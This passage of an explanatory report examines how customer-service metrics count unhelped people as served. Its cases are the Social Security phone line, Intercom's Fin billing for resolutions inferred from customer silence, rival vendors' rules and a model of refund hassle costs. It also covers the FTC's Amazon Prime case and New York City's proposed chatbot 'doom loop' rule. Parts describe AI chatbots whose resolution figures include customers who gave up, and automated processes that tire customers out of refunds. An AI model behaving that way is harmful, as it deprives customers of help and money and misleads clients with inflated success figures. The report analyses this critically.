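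They also concluded that service had improved, and the figures that do not rely on zero waits or automated calls support this. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the average wait for a callback from 109 minutes to 62. The new phone platform could hold far more calls before giving a busy message. From July, about 1,000 field-office employees a day were also available to answer the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

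The improvement continued in fiscal 2026. From October to April, employees served 22.9 million callers on the national line, up from 17.5 million in the same months a year earlier, according to the table the Social Security Administration sent to Congress. Self-service calls fell from 24.7 million to 13.2 million. Even if only half of the automated calls helped, the share of calls served rose from 51% to 61%. The table shows a 95% increase in self-service calls because it compares 2026 with 2024.

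Part of this gain came from serving fewer callers to field offices. Employees there served 11.8 million in those months, down from 15.3 million. Across both kinds of line, employees served about 6% more callers than the year before, compared with 31% more on the national line alone.

### Metrics and audits in 2026

In October 2026 the agency announced the best performance in its history. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year, no busy messages in the last six months, and 40% of calls handled by automation. It is unclear whether the 40% is a share of calls received or only of calls served. The agency may be leaving out calls that nobody served, since in the figures to April automation handled 37% of calls served but 27% of calls received.

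The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026 alone. If it still records accepted callbacks as zero minutes, this average could mean that employees answered almost immediately or that most callers who would have had to wait took a callback.

ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports that the Inspector General's spring report to Congress also described measurable improvement in phone service. In January, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2026) had still listed better telephone service among the things the agency needed to achieve. None of the reports in *Social Security Administration Publishes Six New Audit Reports* (2026), from October, is about the phone line.

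Automation has also spread to field office phone lines, which the 2025 audit left out. Every caller to a field office now has an automated option, and the agency counted 5.7 million of those callers as served by self-service between October 2025 and April 2026, four times as many as a year earlier.

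## Intercom's Fin: billing for resolutions inferred from silence

The Social Security Administration improved its statistics by counting unhelped callers as served. Some software companies also get paid when they count customers this way. Under outcome-based pricing, an AI software company charges for results, such as solved customer problems, instead of for each employee who uses the software. In a 2026 survey of companies building AI products, 23% used this kind of pricing, up from 18% six months earlier (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*).

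Intercom began charging per resolution for its support assistant, Fin, in 2023. Client businesses usually pay $0.99 per resolution, and Intercom can count one when a customer reads an answer and writes nothing more. The company renamed itself Fin on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), though its help pages still call it Intercom. A month later Salesforce, which sells a competing assistant, confirmed plans to buy the company (Hale, 2026, *Salesforce snaps up customer service software giant Fin for $3.6bn*).

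### When Intercom charges

Intercom's help page on billing, as of 22 November 2026, lists two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Each costs the client $0.99, and Intercom charges at most once per conversation.

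Fin must have given an actual answer for Intercom to bill a resolution, so a reply to a greeting doesn't count. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer stops replying, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing. It also charges nothing if the customer asks for a human, or if Fin detects frustration and transfers the customer.

In *Fin AI Agent reporting*, another of Intercom's help pages, Sher defines "abandoned" as leaving before Fin could provide an answer, so the category excludes someone who gives up after a useless answer. Intercom acknowledges in its billing FAQ that a customer who is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and that the client pays for it. It suggests that clients set up rules to transfer frustrated customers sooner.

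The billing page doesn't specify how long a customer must be silent before Intercom counts a resolution. In April 2025, an Intercom employee said the period was 24 hours after Fin's last answer, replying in bosbeest's (2025) forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*. It is unclear whether that figure still applies. The length of the period has less effect on the final bill because Intercom deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period.

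The billing rules are harder to follow when a customer asks for a human and Fin replies by asking for more details. Clients can switch this prompt on, and it is a mild form of the opt-out retention used on phone lines. According to Sher, in *Deploy Fin AI Agent over chat*, a customer who ignores the prompt is passed to the client's team at no charge. But according to the billing page, Intercom marks such a conversation as resolved and charges for it. That statement appears in an answer about human colleagues joining a conversation, so the colleague's arrival may make the difference, but neither page explains this. If the billing page is right, a client can pay for a resolution after the customer has asked for a person.

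Intercom says that in its own tests the prompt raised both confirmed resolutions and customer satisfaction. That is better evidence than a fall in transfers would be, since customers who give up do not usually confirm that their problem was solved.

### Four customers

Suppose four people ask an online shop why their new headphones won't connect, and Fin sends each the same instructions. None replies at first.

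| What the customer does | What Intercom records | What the shop pays |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions, which work, and leaves | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Follows the instructions, which fail, and gives up | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Leaves, then reopens the same chat to ask for more help | Intercom removes the resolution | Nothing, unless Fin then resolves the reopened chat |
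| Leaves, then emails or calls three days later | Assumed resolution, and a separate new contact | $0.99, plus another charge if Fin resolves the new contact |

The first two customers look identical in the records. If the second had typed "That didn't answer my question" before leaving, the shop would not have been charged. Under the definitions in Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, a negative reply rules out an assumed resolution, and if Fin doesn't transfer the customer, the conversation stays "pending". Intercom still includes people who leave after such a reply in Fin's deflection rate. So the charge for a failed conversation can depend on whether the customer complains, and a worn-down customer may well leave without complaining.

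Deducting the charge for the third customer is a useful protection because it corrects a mistake without anyone having to read the conversation. It does not cover the fourth customer, who starts a new conversation. evidueMaker (2026) raised this case on Intercom's forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, and disclosed an interest in building a product to address it. In bosbeest's thread, another user recalled Intercom saying on a call that it does not bill for an assumed resolution if the customer talks to a human within 24 hours, even on another ticket. The current billing page does not mention this exception, and it would not apply after three days anyway.

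Intercom does report a recontact rate, the share of conversations in which the customer had another conversation resolved in the previous 24, 48 or 72 hours. A client could easily misread this rate because the denominator is all conversations, not just resolved ones. If a shop has 1,000 conversations and 400 resolutions, and 40 of those customers start a new conversation within 24 hours, the 24-hour recontact rate is 4%, although 10% of resolutions led to another contact. The rate also leaves out calls to a phone system that isn't connected to Intercom, so a client has to link its own records across channels to find them.

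### When a human colleague steps in

The longest dispute on Intercom's forum was about charges for conversations in which staff had corrected Fin. The user bosbeest works for a company that makes photo equipment for museums and theme parks, where a broken machine quickly produces a queue of annoyed visitors. bosbeest wrote that when Fin gave a wrong answer, staff often replied before the customer asked for a human, and Intercom then counted Fin's answer as an assumed resolution and charged for it. These posts are users' own accounts, and people with a complaint are more likely to write one.

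Staff could avoid the charge, bosbeest wrote, only by watching a stressed customer try useless instructions until the customer asked for a person. During a server outage, the company replied immediately to everyone who wrote in and paid about a dollar for each reply.

According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule to stop clients from cheating. Otherwise, a client could avoid ever paying by replying after every good answer, before the customer confirmed it. The worry is understandable, because although a full contact with a human agent costs far more than $0.99, an agent can send "Let us know if you need anything else" in seconds. Another user proposed letting clients cancel charges in these cases and investigating those who did so unusually often, which seems a reasonable compromise.

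Intercom's employees first recommended better documentation and settings. In May 2025, one of them agreed that stepping in should count as good judgment and passed the thread on internally. At an event on 21 May, Intercom announced that it would not bill for a conversation if a human colleague replied after Fin. The announcement was a mistake, and the company withdrew it in replies to *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), saying that what matters is whether the customer asks for further help. When bosbeest objected that the promise had been on a large slide beside Intercom's chief product officer, an employee apologised and said the company was considering changes to how it measured resolutions. Intercom's November 2026 billing page still has the restored rule.

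In the second thread, bosbeest also counted results for 40 tickets involving Fin over four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 as resolved, but by bosbeest's count Fin had not solved 9 of them. The post gives a true resolution rate of 12.5%, though 7 out of 40 is 17.5%. Both figures are far below the reported 40%, but the sample was small, the requests were unusually difficult, and bosbeest was already in a dispute with Intercom.

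Others had milder complaints. In *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, Wright (2026) reported a wide gap between confirmed and assumed resolutions and said many of the assumed ones were unresolved, mostly those with complex or personal questions. Wright tried a rule to transfer customers who went quiet, but Fin then passed everyone to the team without answering. In evidueMaker's thread, a user with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited Fin several times and typically found only a handful of false resolutions. This user blamed most of them on customers who ignored the instructions or disliked a correct answer. The user was partly judging whether Fin's answers were good, but a customer can get a good answer and still have the problem.

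Customers now have fewer ways to signal what happened. Under Intercom's April 2025 rules, they could press a "That helped" or "Get more help" button. The next month, Intercom's support team told bosbeest that it was phasing the buttons out, and the current definition mentions only typed replies. Typing takes more effort than pressing a button, so the change may have led more customers to leave without responding.

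### The argument for charging on silence

If Intercom charged only for confirmed resolutions, it would go unpaid for much of its useful work or have to raise its price, because many satisfied customers leave without saying so. Suppose that 60 of every 100 conversations now produce a charge, but only 20 customers confirm. The price would have to triple from $0.99 to $2.97 to bring in the same revenue. Charging this way would also give Intercom a reason to pester customers for confirmation and its clients a reason to make confirming awkward.

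The current rule puts some risk on the seller. According to Rike and Buchanan, Intercom originally charged $0.99 per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21, so it lost money until its costs fell. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), Intercom's chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, argues that this kind of pricing ties revenue to how well Fin performs. A seller that charged for every conversation would earn as much from a failure, such as a customer demanding a human, as from a success.

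It is also better than rewarding containment alone. In an article published by OpenAI, Mike Gozzo, an executive at the chatbot company Ada, said that many products could easily contain 80–100% of inquiries while giving customers quite poor experiences.

But the improvement is smaller than the word "resolution" suggests. Let R again be the share of conversations that the assistant resolves, and let S be the share in which someone gives up silently after an answer. Leaving aside later deductions and other special cases:

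Intercom's revenue per conversation = $0.99 × (R + S)

Containment is R + A, where A is everyone who abandons the assistant. S is the same except that it leaves out people who complained or left before getting an answer. Intercom therefore earns as much from a customer who quietly gives up after getting an answer as from one who was helped.

In the earlier invented example, hiding the button for reaching a human made 100 more people per 1,000 give up. If they all leave silently after an answer, Intercom earns an extra $99. The client pays that $99 but avoids $1,350 in agents' time, so it saves a net $1,251, even though 90 fewer people get help. The client therefore has a much stronger short-term incentive than Intercom to hide the button, and it also controls most of the settings. It can also tell Fin to close the conversation and give out a phone number instead of transferring the customer.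 The savings may not last, since some of those customers will call and others will take their business elsewhere.

Several things work against the incentive. Fin transfers customers by default when it detects frustration, and the client pays nothing for those transfers. Clients can find and read every conversation they paid for, so a complaint in bosbeest's thread that nobody could check the charges now seems out of date. In March 2026 Intercom also began charging for some transfers where the client has set up a procedure that ends with a human. For example, Fin can gather the details of a disputed transaction and pass them to an employee. Intercom charges the same $0.99 for this, so in those conversations it no longer has a financial reason to keep the customer away from a person.

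Nothing in Intercom's documentation suggests that the company designs Fin to tire people out. But a company that chose between two versions of an assistant by counting billable resolutions could pick the worse one without realising.

Asking more of the silent customers whether their problem was solved would help. Since June 2026, Fin has been able to email people who go quiet, by default after 24 hours, so that clients can confirm the outcome "rather than assuming it" (Intercom, *Follow-Up for Email*, 2026). Clients can change the delay or turn the emails off. In live chat, Fin follows up after four minutes, and the follow-up does not affect whether the conversation counts as resolved. Four minutes may be too soon for someone who is still trying the instructions.

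### How Microsoft, Zendesk and Salesforce treat silence

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, how a session is classified depends on when the customer stops replying. Ignoring the closing question counts as a resolution, but a session that times out after 15 minutes without being resolved or transferred counts as abandoned. Someone who leaves straight after a bad answer may therefore count as abandoned in Copilot Studio and as an assumed resolution in Fin. A chatbot's designer can shift sessions from abandoned to resolved in Copilot Studio by having the chatbot ask the closing question sooner.

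Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, counts a conversation as resolved after 72 hours without activity only if an AI evaluation finds that the chatbot's reply was relevant. For support tickets, a language model reads the text to decide whether the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved. Zendesk does not charge for conversations that fail the evaluation. This is stricter than Fin's rule, since the client should not be charged when a customer goes silent after an obviously irrelevant answer.

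The check is limited because the model can read the headphone instructions but can't tell whether the headphones connected. It also lets the seller's software judge work that the seller bills for. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for people comparing assistants, calls this an inherent conflict of interest. The criticism is fair, although Intercom bills when users stop replying, without requiring any such judgment.

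One Zendesk client described a different failure in a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*. A customer received suggested articles before a weekend, and a human did not reply until Monday, more than 72 hours later. By then the system had tagged the request as an automated resolution, counting the company's delay as a sign that the customer was satisfied. The client said about 30% of roughly 100 test tickets were not really resolved automatically.

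In May 2026 Zendesk separated the rate it reports from the resolutions it charges for. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), a "contained" resolution is a meaningful request that the assistant handled without a human or a follow-up. A "verified" resolution also has signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Clients pay only for the verified ones, but the reported rate now includes both:

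old rate = verified ÷ all conversations

new rate = (contained + verified) ÷ all conversations

If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 200 are contained, counting the contained ones raises the rate from 40% to 60% without changing the bill. Zendesk therefore uses a stricter standard for charging clients than for reporting the assistant's performance to them. It also introduced a table of the tickets behind each charge, which it announced that month (Zendesk, 2026). In November it launched plans with no per-employee fee, in which clients pay for eligible resolved issues and Zendesk evaluates the quality of each outcome, according to AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026).

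Salesforce makes the most generous promise. It charges per resolution for its Help Agent, but nothing if the customer asks for a human or "walks away unhappy". How much this protects clients depends on how well the software recognises unhappy customers who write nothing. If Salesforce completes its purchase of Fin, it will also own an assistant whose clients are charged for some customers who leave unhappy.

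### The 76% resolution rate

Fin's website reports an average resolution rate of 76% across more than 12,000 clients, with 2 million resolutions a week. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a marketing guide, says that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions" and that clients pay only when the problem is solved. The billing FAQ contradicts this by saying that clients pay when a frustrated customer simply leaves.

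The figure has also risen surprisingly fast. In March 2026 Curran gave an average of 67% and said it had increased every month. According to the website, it rises 1% a month, which would bring the average to about 70% by June. But when Salesforce announced the purchase in June, it quoted 76%.

A change in the formula may explain part of the jump. In the summer of 2026 Intercom stopped counting conversations in which Fin was active but had no chance to answer, for example because the client's rules sent the customer straight to a human. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives an example in which Fin resolves 250 conversations both before and after the change, but its resolution rate rises from 33% to 50% because the denominator falls from 750 to 500. The new formula is a defensible measure of Fin's answers. Clients began to see it on 25 June, after the 76% figure was public, so it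 is unclear which formula produced that figure. The client base had also grown, which could have moved the average either way.

Intercom does not say how much of the 76% is assumed. Each client can see its own confirmed and assumed rates, and in early 2025 one client using an older version of Fin reported in bosbeest's first thread that confirmed resolutions had risen from 15% to almost 30%. Intercom uses confirmed resolutions when it advertises improvements to the AI models behind Fin, such as an 8.6% gain for its latest answering model. This is sensible, because a worse model could also leave more people silent.

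An analysis by Outlearn, a competitor of Intercom, shows how much the resolution rate can depend on how silence is counted. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović analysed 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn's own support assistant. The assistant closed 45.9% of them without a human and transferred 5.7%. In the other 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped after a quick answer. Counting all those visitors as helped would raise the resolution rate to 94.3%.

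Outlearn has an interest in making its rivals' numbers look inflated, and Jovanović accepts that Outlearn's assistant may be worse than Fin. The 94.3% is an upper limit, since some of those visitors may have left before getting an answer, and Fin's rule would exclude them. The 45.9% includes every conversation that the assistant closed without a human, whether or not the user said they were helped. Jovanović says that the share of users who confirmed they were helped is lower still, but Outlearn does not publish it.

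## Refunds and cancellations: companies that gain when customers give up

A company saves a few dollars of an agent's time when a customer gives up on a question about headphones. If the customer gives up on a refund or a cancellation, the company also keeps the customer's money, so it has a reason to make the process tiring even if a quick one would cost no more to run.

### How a tiring complaints process can pay

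Many companies divide customer service into levels. The first agent can offer only a little, and customers who want more must reach a manager. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, argue that this arrangement can help the company pay out less. Reaching the manager takes time and patience, which economists call a hassle cost, and some customers will decide the extra money isn't worth it.

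*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), a general-audience article about the research, describes a call centre that worked this way. Its agents could offer a replacement or check on an order, but they told callers who insisted on a refund to phone the company's US headquarters during business hours.

A stripped-down version of the argument makes four assumptions:

- The company owes the customer an amount v.
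- The first agent can pay up to a limit L, which is less than v.
- The customer can get the rest from a manager, at a hassle cost of h.
- The customer goes on to the manager only if the extra money is worth more than the hassle.

The customer therefore continues if

v − L > h

and otherwise accepts L. Let g be the share of claimants who stop at the first agent, and s the average amount the company keeps by not paying them in full. Each claimant who continues costs the company an extra contact, e. Let k be the future profit the company loses, on average per claimant, because the hassle drives customers away. The hassle is profitable if

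g × s > (1 − g) × e + k

Nobody stops if continuing would gain them more than h, so s can't be larger than h. Making the process more tiring raises h and makes more people stop.

Suppose a shop owes refunds to 1,000 customers: 200 each of $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. The first level of support can pay each customer $10, and getting the rest takes time and causes frustration that the customer would pay $35 to avoid. Customers with a $20 or $40 claim would gain only $10 or $30 by continuing, so those 400 people take the $10. The other 600 continue and get full refunds. The shop keeps $8,000 of the $60,000 it owes.

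Whether this is worth it depends on the cost of the extra contacts. The table uses the median costs in Moncus's benchmarks, $13.50 for a contact with a human and $1.84 for self-service, and leaves out any lost business.

| Invented example, 1,000 refund claims | People who settle for $10 | Refunds paid | Cost of contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pays everyone in full | 0 | $60,000 | $13,500 | $73,500 |
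| An agent offers $10, and a manager pays the rest | 400 | $52,000 | $21,600 | $73,600 |
| A chatbot pays everyone in full | 0 | $60,000 | $1,840 | $61,840 |
| A chatbot offers $10, and an agent pays the rest | 400 | $52,000 | $9,940 | $61,940 |
| A chatbot offers $10, and a second automated process pays the rest | 400 | $52,000 | $2,944 | $54,944 |

If customers have to reach a human to get the full amount, the extra steps cost the shop slightly more than they save. If those steps are automated too, the shop ends up $6,896 better off than if its chatbot simply paid everyone. Customers lose far more than the shop gains, because 400 of them miss out on $8,000 in total and the other 600 put up with $21,000 worth of hassle.

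With different claims or costs, adding hassle could also be profitable when a human handles the second level. But automation matters in this example because it makes extra steps very cheap for the company, while the customer still loses as much time to them. It also makes prompt payment cheap, and the chatbot that pays everyone in full costs the shop much less than either process that starts with a human agent.

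The shop's gain also depends on the small first offer. If the chatbot in the last row could not offer anything, only the customers with $20 claims would give up, and the gain would fall from $6,896 to $2,528.

### Arguments for the hassle, and limits on it

The best defence of the hassle is that it discourages false claims as well as small ones, a finding in the University of Minnesota's summary of the study. But in the example, someone who falsely claims $100 will persist, while someone with an honest $40 claim will give up. Hassle deters dishonest customers more than honest ones only if the dishonest ones expect to get less by continuing, perhaps because the manager will ask for proof. In that case, the company could ask everyone for proof at the start.

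An earlier abstract, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), describes a search for the structure that minimises payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints. That condition matters less to customers than it may seem, because the shop in the example could truthfully advertise that it honours every valid claim, since it pays each one in full if the customer persists.

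Competition and reputation both affect the result through k. In the last row of the table, the hassle stops being profitable if it costs the shop more than about $6.90 in future profit per claimant. A shop whose customers buy every month and can easily go elsewhere would probably lose more than that. According to RetailWire, Zhu told the Minneapolis *Star Tribune* that businesses fighting for market share often prioritize service, and predicted that even Amazon's service would get worse once it faced less competition. This prediction follows from the model but isn't evidence that the model is right. Reputation protects customers only if they complain to others, and someone who gives up on $10 may never mention it.

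Dealing with customer service is also harder for some people than for others. *Why is customer service so bad?* cites studies and surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs. A customer in the example who faced $60 of hassle instead of $35, perhaps because of a job that doesn't allow phone calls during business hours, would also give up on a $60 claim. A company that serves many such people has more to gain from a tiring process.

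### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Subscriptions make hassle more profitable for the company, because the customer keeps paying until the cancellation goes through. Someone who would pay $35 to avoid the hassle of cancelling a $15 monthly subscription may put it off every month, because one more month costs only $15, and end up paying $180 over a year.

In the best-known case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 over how it signed people up for Prime, its paid membership, and how it let them cancel. The main law in the case, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), requires companies that sell subscriptions online to get clear consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

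Customers leaving Prime had to go through several screens, decline special offers and confirm their decision more than once, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*. In its complaint, the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to join. Amazon's internal name for the process was "Iliad", which California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* explains as a comparison with the long siege in Homer's epic. Amazon simplified the process in April 2023, about two months before the lawsuit.

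In 2022 Business Insider reported, citing internal documents, that cancellations had dropped by 14% at one point in 2017, after Amazon introduced Iliad, as fewer members reached the final page. This is the only public figure for Iliad's effect, and no court has tested it.

Even if the figure is exact, it has the same weakness as a containment rate. Some members who didn't finish had presumably seen a reminder of what they would lose, or a cheaper offer, and changed their minds. Others got tired or believed they had already cancelled. Both groups reduce cancellations and keep paying. If 1,000 people set out to cancel a $15 monthly subscription and 140 of them stay for three more months, the company collects an extra $6,300, whatever their reasons.

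### What the FTC alleged and what Amazon admitted

The FTC alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent and knowingly made it hard to cancel. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* reports the FTC's claim that the cancellation process was meant to prevent cancellations. It also includes two widely reported remarks from internal documents: that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world", and that leading people into unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer". Both remarks are about sign-ups, so they are weak evidence of why the cancellation process was long.

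Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking customers' billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. The judge also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The ruling on billing details was also about sign-ups. A jury was going to decide whether Prime was unlawfully difficult to cancel, but the two sides settled on 25 September 2025, a few days into what was meant to be a 30-day trial, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

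Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. In PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*, a spokesman said the company and its executives had "always followed the law" and that it worked hard to make joining and cancelling simple.

According to the FTC's announcement (2025), Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to stop unlawful enrolment and cancellation practices. Goodwin adds that Amazon must clearly disclose how to join and how to cancel. The two executives the FTC also sued paid nothing, but must comply with the order for three years.

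Some customers who had joined through particular pages automatically got refunds of up to $51. Amazon had to set up a claims process for more than 30 million people who might have been affected by the other issues in the case, including the cancellation process. People who had given up on cancelling therefore had to complete another procedure to get their money back. If Dukes and Zhu are right, many probably would not bother for such a small sum.

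### Intended, tolerated and hidden hassle

A company that gains when customers give up may have planned for them to do so. Dukes and Zhu wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that some companies "purposely make callers jump through hoops", hoping they will give up. Another company may notice that people are giving up but leave the process alone because fixing it would cost money. A third may not know that people are giving up, because its reports count them as served.

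Customers can't tell whether a company intended to obstruct them, tolerated the obstruction, or didn't know about it, because they go through the same menus in each case. The evidence has to come from inside the company, such as a plan with fewer refunds as its goal, a warning that managers read and ignored, or a dashboard that couldn't have shown the problem. The FTC's 2023 complaint alleged both intent and tolerance at Amazon. It described the main purpose of the cancellation process as stopping people from cancelling, and alleged that executives slowed or rejected simpler versions because these would have hurt profits.

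The Social Security phone line looks more like a case of hidden failure, since the agency counted a call as served if the automated system had logged any response. Intercom's clients are harder to classify, because a client that has read the billing FAQ knows that some "resolved" customers left frustrated, even if its dashboard doesn't show how many.

Hidden hassle can also develop without anyone planning it. Suppose a team tests two cancellation pages and keeps the one that leads to fewer cancellations. That page may work by tiring people out, but the test result would look the same if it had persuaded them to stay. Better measurement would help this team, but it would do much less about a company that knows its customers are giving up and prefers it that way. Several governments have turned to legal rules for this reason.

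### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints", avoid refunds and leave mistakes uncorrected, according to Sundaram (2026), *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Levine previously ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency when it sued Amazon.

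The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, and to any customer service system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, including old phone menus as well as AI chatbots. The rule has three main parts.

The simplest requirement is disclosure. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it did not clearly tell people at the start that they were not dealing with a human.

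The rule would also ban what the city calls "doom loops". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a business that promises customer service would break the rule if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. Brinsa describes the test as what happens to the customer, so the rule could cover a company that never meant to wear anyone down.

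The third part concerns the way out. If a business offers no route to a person, the city would presume that it is breaking the rule, and the business would have to show otherwise. The route should take a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", which puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could instead offer one of seven alternatives:

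- the hours when staff are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and ask for a callback, with a stated time for the reply

Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, summarises the rule as requiring businesses to connect people to a human quickly if the chatbot can't help. The list of alternatives makes the duty weaker, because a customer who gets an email address has left the chatbot but may still wait a long time for an answer.

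Still, the single step would affect some common practices. Vonage's imaginary pizza shop, which transfers a caller only after the third request in a row, would seem to fail the test. An assistant that asks one question about the problem before transferring the customer is a closer case, and the result may depend on whether the customer can ignore the question and still reach the queue.

Some customers want something simpler than immediate access to a person. Brinsa describes an anonymous public comment from someone who had spent more than four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's automated phone system to leave information the staff had asked for, when a voicemail inbox would have been enough.

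### Fines, restitution and the city's reasons

A business would pay $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. At Moncus's median of $13.50 per contact, a business saves $525 by keeping 39 people away from a human agent, and $3,500 by keeping away about 260. A large company could treat the fine as a minor expense if one badly designed menu counted as a single violation, but the fines would be far larger than the savings if each affected customer counted separately.

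Businesses would also owe restitution to the people they harmed. For refunds, this may be the more effective penalty because it removes the gain from keeping the money. But the city would first have to find out who gave up and what they were owed, and a business that logs these customers as served may have no record of which ones gave up.

The city bases its case for the rule partly on money that customers lose, such as unauthorised charges and refunds they can't get. It cites Gartner's 2023 finding that chatbot users got a much smaller share of their billing disputes resolved than of their returns and cancellations. According to a statement by the campaign group Protect Borrowers, *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), the city also cites research by the group and a centre at Columbia Law School. The rule would also stop businesses from using their reliance on technology as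 a defence against any violation of the laws that the department enforces.

The department needs a rule because, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains, it can't challenge a practice as unconscionable (roughly, as taking unfair advantage of consumers) until it completes a long rulemaking process. A bill introduced on 12 November would let it act faster.

### Objections and timetable

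In October the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the city's broader plans for AI in testimony to the City Council on a package of AI bills. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, argues that broad definitions of words such as "chatbot" could cover routine customer service tools, and that businesses can't prepare for standards that officials haven't yet defined.

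The testimony addresses those bills, not the department's rule, but both arguments are relevant to the rule. The complaint about breadth is weaker, since an old phone menu can trap a caller as easily as a new chatbot can. The complaint about vague standards is stronger because businesses and the city could easily disagree about when a queue is "unreasonably" long, or how many irrelevant answers make a loop.

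Another objection is that an easy exit costs money, because some people will take questions to human agents that the assistant could have answered. This also lengthens the queue for customers who need a person. The alternatives on the list reduce the cost, especially for small businesses, but they do so by letting the business delay human contact.

The city set a public hearing for 19 November. Two days earlier, WilmerHale still listed the rule as a proposal and advised companies to comment before the city finalized the text. Levine has said the start date depends partly on how many comments arrive, and that companies will get a transition period.

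### What the rule would make businesses count

According to Brinsa, businesses would have to produce two counts at least annually: the number of automated conversations that were resolved with no human involved, and the number in which the customer had used the same system within the past 72 hours. Brinsa sees the second count as a check on the first, and points out that "resolved" is a stricter word than "contained".

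In practice it may not be much stricter. Intercom and Microsoft both count some conversations as resolved when the customer goes silent. Unless the city requires better evidence, a business could report its containment rate under another name.

The 72-hour count is more useful because it can include people who came back after a bad answer. But like any count of repeat contacts, it misses anyone who gives up for good, so a slightly tiring system might look worse than an extremely tiring one. If 100 unhelped customers return the next day, the business has to count them as repeat users, but if the system wears them down until they stop trying, the business might record all 100 as resolved.

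The rule would also require logs of individual interactions. According to the summary on Brinsa's blog, *Chatbots Behaving Badly*, these logs would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether anyone then corrected the charge or returned the call. They could at least show how many people asked for a human and never reached one, which a containment rate does not.

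### Exits and outcomes in other rules

Regulators were concerned about this before the current assistants existed. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a report on banks' chatbots, which warned that customers could get stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. The report did not give customers a right to reach a person or require banks to measure anything.

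California created a right to a human the month before the October proposal that New York City's mayor called the first of its kind in the country, though the proposal's ban on doom loops may be a first. *Customer Service Wait Times* (Lee, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, which applies to companies with revenue of at least $500 million. From 1 January 2027, a customer who asks for a human must get one within 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

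A European Union directive that took effect in June 2026 gives people who buy financial services online the right to ask for a human when the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 is broader. It gives customers of large companies and essential services, such as electricity, the right to speak to a person, and sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average.

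New York City also has a rule on cancelling subscriptions. The department's notice, *Rules Relating to Subscription Cancellations*, says the rule is meant to ensure that people can cancel easily, and WilmerHale summarizes the requirement as making cancellation as easy as signing up. Consumers have been able to file complaints under the rule since 1 October 2026, according to the city's *Click to Cancel* page. The rule deals directly with a process like Iliad because it limits the hassle itself, without requiring anyone to work out why each customer stayed.

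The EU directive and the cancellation rule mainly require companies to give customers a way out. California and Spain also limit waiting times, which companies must measure to comply. Only the New York City chatbot proposal clearly calls for businesses to count resolutions and repeat use, and much would still depend on how "resolved" is defined.

Waiting-time limits can still hide long waits. The Social Security Administration's average hid them by counting accepted callbacks as zero minutes. A Californian company could similarly meet its deadline by booking a next-day appointment, but some customers will have given up by then.

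## Search engines and recommender feeds: what leaving and staying reveal

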